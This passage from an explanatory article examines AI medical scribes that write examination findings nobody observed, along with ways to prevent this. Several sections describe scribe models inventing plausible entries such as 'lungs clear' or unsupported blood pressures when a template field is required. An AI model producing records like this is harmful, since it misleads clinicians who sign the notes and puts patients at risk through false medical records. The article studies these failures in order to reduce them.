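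A scribe could use the same labels to filter entries, accepting one in the examination section only if the clinician stated it as an observation from this visit. That would reject the first four quotes. The filter would need an exception for a nurse who reads out the blood pressure, and it would fail if the software attributed the words to the wrong speaker. The model also assigns the labels, so it could mislabel "I'll have a listen" as an observation. An LLM judge can check whether the quote supports the entry, but a lenient one may accept a weak quote as support for a standard phrase.

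### Searching the recording section by section

An AI scribe can search for the evidence for each section separately before it writes, instead of checking quotes afterwards. In *JYVA at BeTraC*, Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026) built such a system for BeTraC, a competition to write SOAP notes directly from audio.

The system's queries are lists of numbers, not written questions, and the software adjusts them during training until they pick out useful parts of the recording. There are 32 for Subjective, 32 for Objective, and 32 for Assessment and Plan together. The language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, receives what the 96 queries extracted along with the ordinary audio input, then writes the whole note.

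| System | Notes with a valid SOAP structure | Unsupported claims | Notes with unsupported numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition's baseline model | 47% | 9.7% | 15.0% |
| With decoding limits | 98.5% | 9.4% | 60.0% |
| With decoding limits and fine-tuning | 100% | 1.3% | 15.5% |
| Full system with section queries | 99.8% | 0.4% | 7.5% |

The decoding limits capped the note's length and discouraged repetition. They nearly eliminated structural faults, but the share of notes with an unsupported number, such as an invented blood pressure, rose fourfold. This may be because a note with all its sections has more places to put a number. Fine-tuning brought that share back down, and the full system halved it.

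These results are weak evidence about findings from examinations that were not done. The researchers checked support with a program that looked for matching words in the conversation and in the reference note, so if the reference note contained "lungs clear", the phrase could count as supported even when nobody had said it aloud. The full system, which came fourth in the competition's lightweight track, also had extra training on the medical terms in the reference notes, so the separate queries may not fully explain its results.

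A vendor with an ordinary language model could try the same idea with two prompts. The model would first list the sentences in which the clinician reports an observation from this visit, then, in response to a separate prompt, write the examination section from those sentences alone. After a telephone consultation, the list should be empty, so the model would have nothing to rephrase. If the model missed a finding in the first step, the note would leave it blank even though the clinician had reported it.

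### Speaking the examination aloud

Checking the transcript cannot recover a finding that nobody said aloud. In the sore-throat visit, the clinician could say, "Tonsils are red. No swollen glands in the neck. I don't need to listen to your heart or chest today." Together with the temperature, these statements cover all five fields, including the two skipped examinations. Clinicians who narrate usually mention what they find, but mentioning what they skip matters as much here because it lets the scribe truthfully write "not examined".

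*AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* (Marquis, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed doctors who had used DAX Copilot for several months in four emergency departments. Fourteen of the 16 users replied. Nine were satisfied with it overall, but only three of the 13 who answered the question found it helpful for the physical examination. Of the eight who had worked with human scribes, six found the scribes helpful for the examination. With so few respondents, the true shares could be from 8% to 50% for the software and from 41% to 93% for human scribes.

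The written comments suggest some reasons. One doctor mentioned department noise and patients who communicate by nodding. Another thought the software might work better for dictation than for listening to a conversation. A third called it "tough for physical exam".

Seeing which parts of the body the doctor examines doesn't guarantee that a human scribe will write an accurate note. Berdahl and colleagues found about as many unconfirmed entries with a scribe as without one.

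Marquis and colleagues suggest combining AI scribes with the examination templates already in record systems. This would save typing, but it could bring back blocks of normal findings that nobody had checked. A safer combination would take only the headings from the template and get the findings from the recording or the clinician.

A clinician narrating an exam may say "lungs are clear" out of habit, without having listened. The note then contains a false finding, and the source quote matches it exactly.

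### What a camera can add

Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, gave an AI scribe pictures as well as sound. Ten pharmacists wore Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses while they took medication histories from simulated patients, who had their medicine packets with them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in fields such as each drug's name, strength, dose and purpose. The researchers refined the prompt on ten recordings and tested it on 100 others, which gave them 2,160 entries to check. They also ran the same recordings using only the sound.

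| | Video and audio | Audio only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct entries | 2,114 (98%) | 1,750 (81%) |
| Wrong entries | 36 | 52 |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Strength and form correct | 97% | 28% |

The pictures removed nearly all the omissions, mostly because a drug's strength is printed on the packet and people seldom read it out. Wrong entries fell less, from 52 to 36, and that drop could be due to chance. One of the 36 recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns. Another gave pain as the reason for a medicine, though nobody had mentioned pain.

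Many of the 358 omissions in the audio-only test were probably correct blanks, so the result is more encouraging than it looks. Menz and colleagues counted an omission when the scribe marked as missing a detail that was in the video, but a model given only the audio has no evidence for a strength that nobody reads out. This model usually left a field blank rather than filling it in without evidence. The prompt and fields suited that behaviour, but a template full of examination headings might not.

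The study had no physical examination fields, so it doesn't show that a camera would prevent notes from recording findings from examinations that were not done. A camera can read a printed label, but it can't capture the sound in a stethoscope or the feel of a swollen gland. Video could show that the clinician placed a stethoscope on the chest, which would distinguish an examination done without comment from one that never happened, but the clinician would still have to supply the result.

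| Part examined | What video might show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throat | The examination, and perhaps the redness | Whether swallowing hurts |
| Neck | Hands on the neck | Whether the glands are swollen |
| Heart and lungs | A stethoscope on the chest | What the clinician heard |

Work on surgery comes closer to detecting whether a clinician performed an action. Menz and colleagues cite a system that documented the steps of robotic prostate operations from video with 87% accuracy across 158 cases. Those steps happen in full view of a camera that is already recording, whereas smart glasses capture only what the clinician is looking at, and a clinician examining a patient's abdomen by hand may well be looking at the patient's face.

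The pharmacy study also had favourable conditions, with good light, little noise and newly printed labels. The report included images of the packets and a transcript, which were enough to resolve all ten omissions. This feature would be useful in any scribe because an image beside an entry, like a quote, lets the clinician check the evidence without having to remember the visit.

### Asking the clinician to fill the gap

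If a finding is in neither the audio nor the video, only the clinician can supply it. The draft note can present the gap in three ways, which differ most when a busy clinician does nothing about it.

| Lungs field in the draft | If the clinician does nothing | What a later reader may conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | The field stays empty | Normal, not examined or forgotten |
| "[Add finding or mark as not examined]" | The request stays visible, or the software blocks signing | Nobody has answered yet |
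| "Clear on both sides" | The finding enters the record | Somebody listened to the lungs |

If the clinician overlooks a pre-filled normal value, the record may therefore be false, whereas an overlooked placeholder leaves it incomplete. Doctors already overlook pre-filled text, as in the case of the patient with the toe ulcer, whose notes described examinations of both legs.

Police forces use placeholders of this kind. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, which drafts police reports from the camera's audio. Like an AI scribe, it has no visual information about what happened. According to Axon, each draft contains several "[insert]" statements, which officers must fill in before they can copy the text or submit the report. Axon's *Draft One Product Card* also requires them to sign off on the report's accuracy.

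When Axon launched the product, Police Magazine reported that officers could meet the requirement by removing a placeholder instead of filling it in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found in a 2025 investigation that officers can delete the placeholders quickly. Spitzer-Williams, Axon's product lead, told Police Magazine that the company wants enough "friction points" to make officers take each step seriously, while still saving them time.

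Clinicians must be able to decline to enter a finding in a medical note. If the software accepted only a lung finding, a clinician who had not examined the lungs would be under pressure to invent one, as a model is when a field is required. But deleting the placeholder leaves the same ambiguous gap as an empty field. The software should make the clinician either enter a finding or mark the lungs as not examined, perhaps with one of the standard reason codes. A button that marked every remaining field as normal would undo the benefit.

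No published study seems to have tested whether officers fill these gaps truthfully. The product makes this hard to test. EFF found no record of whether a mistake in a finished report came from the officer or the AI. A test would need the original draft, the officer's changes and the camera's video to show what happened. Clinics rarely have video, but a vendor could at least keep each draft with the signed note and record who filled each gap.

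Software can also prompt for information before or during drafting. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* recommends completing the other fields of the report first, because Draft One uses the data in them. A competing product, Truleo's Field Notes, prompts officers for specific details, such as any children, their birth dates and any injuries on a domestic call, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office. A scribe could show the question "Did you examine the neck?" at the end of a sore-throat visit, while the clinician still remembers. It would have to use such questions sparingly, because a clinician who gets a dozen after every patient may start clicking through them.

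### How well reviewers catch errors

As Fox and colleagues point out, the usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. Biro and colleagues tested a similar assumption in 2025 with drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether their edits removed the errors.

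On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty replies. Most of the drafts were sound, as they would be in practice, so the physicians could easily have got used to approving them. But the study was a simulation with only four faulty drafts, and physicians may take more care when a real patient will read the answer. The physicians in the study also had no visit to remember, whereas a clinician who reviews a scribe's draft knows which examinations took place, at least while the memory is fresh.

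Review works much better on errors that look wrong on the page, as speech recognition errors often do, than on a plausible entry such as "lungs clear" when nobody examined the lungs. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a Dutch scribe that turned the drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun.

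Suppose that 100 drafts each contain one invented lung examination. About 67 would enter the record if clinicians missed two thirds of them, as in the message study, and about 12 would if clinicians caught as large a share as the reviewers of the speech-recognition notes did. Nobody has measured how often clinicians miss invented examinations, but the higher figure is more likely because the findings are plausible and well written.

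Surveys of users can't show how many errors clinicians miss, because they count only the errors that users notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) surveyed 141 UK general practitioners who use AI scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. The share of documentation they corrected varied widely, with 41% correcting nearly all of it and 16% correcting a tenth or less. Some of the 16% may have better products or simpler visits, and others may be missing errors.

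In a pilot of the scribe Abridge in Hawaii, the only safety check was the clinicians' own review. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) report in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* that clinicians rated 87% of 494 notes favourably for accuracy and said that 21% needed no edits. Clinicians may have said a note needed no edits because it was accurate or because they missed its errors. The researchers acknowledge that such self-audits are prone to bias.

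Better scribes may also make reviewers less careful. Bala (2026) makes this argument about the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, warning that reviewers are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. One of the errors in that pilot was a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it.

Even with these measures, the usual position is that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed", as *Transforming Cardiology with AI* puts it. This is the view of practising cardiologists, not a regulator's ruling. Reddy and colleagues, who compared AI scribes with human note-takers, recommend using the software only for drafts that a clinician reviews and edits, according to RT Magazine. Police departments apply the same principle. The City of Boulder, in Colorado, warns that Draft One's narratives can contain mistakes and says users must sign off on a draft's accuracy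 before using it in a report.

Clinicians are responsible for errors in the notes they sign, but that doesn't make the errors easier to see, so the review screen should help clinicians find them. It could list the examination findings separately, show the supporting quote beside each one, and put those with weak evidence at the top. A clinic could test such a screen by repeating Biro and colleagues' design with notes from simulated visits. Some drafts would record an examination that the clinician had not done. Half the clinicians would see the quotes, and the clinic would count how many false findings each group signed.
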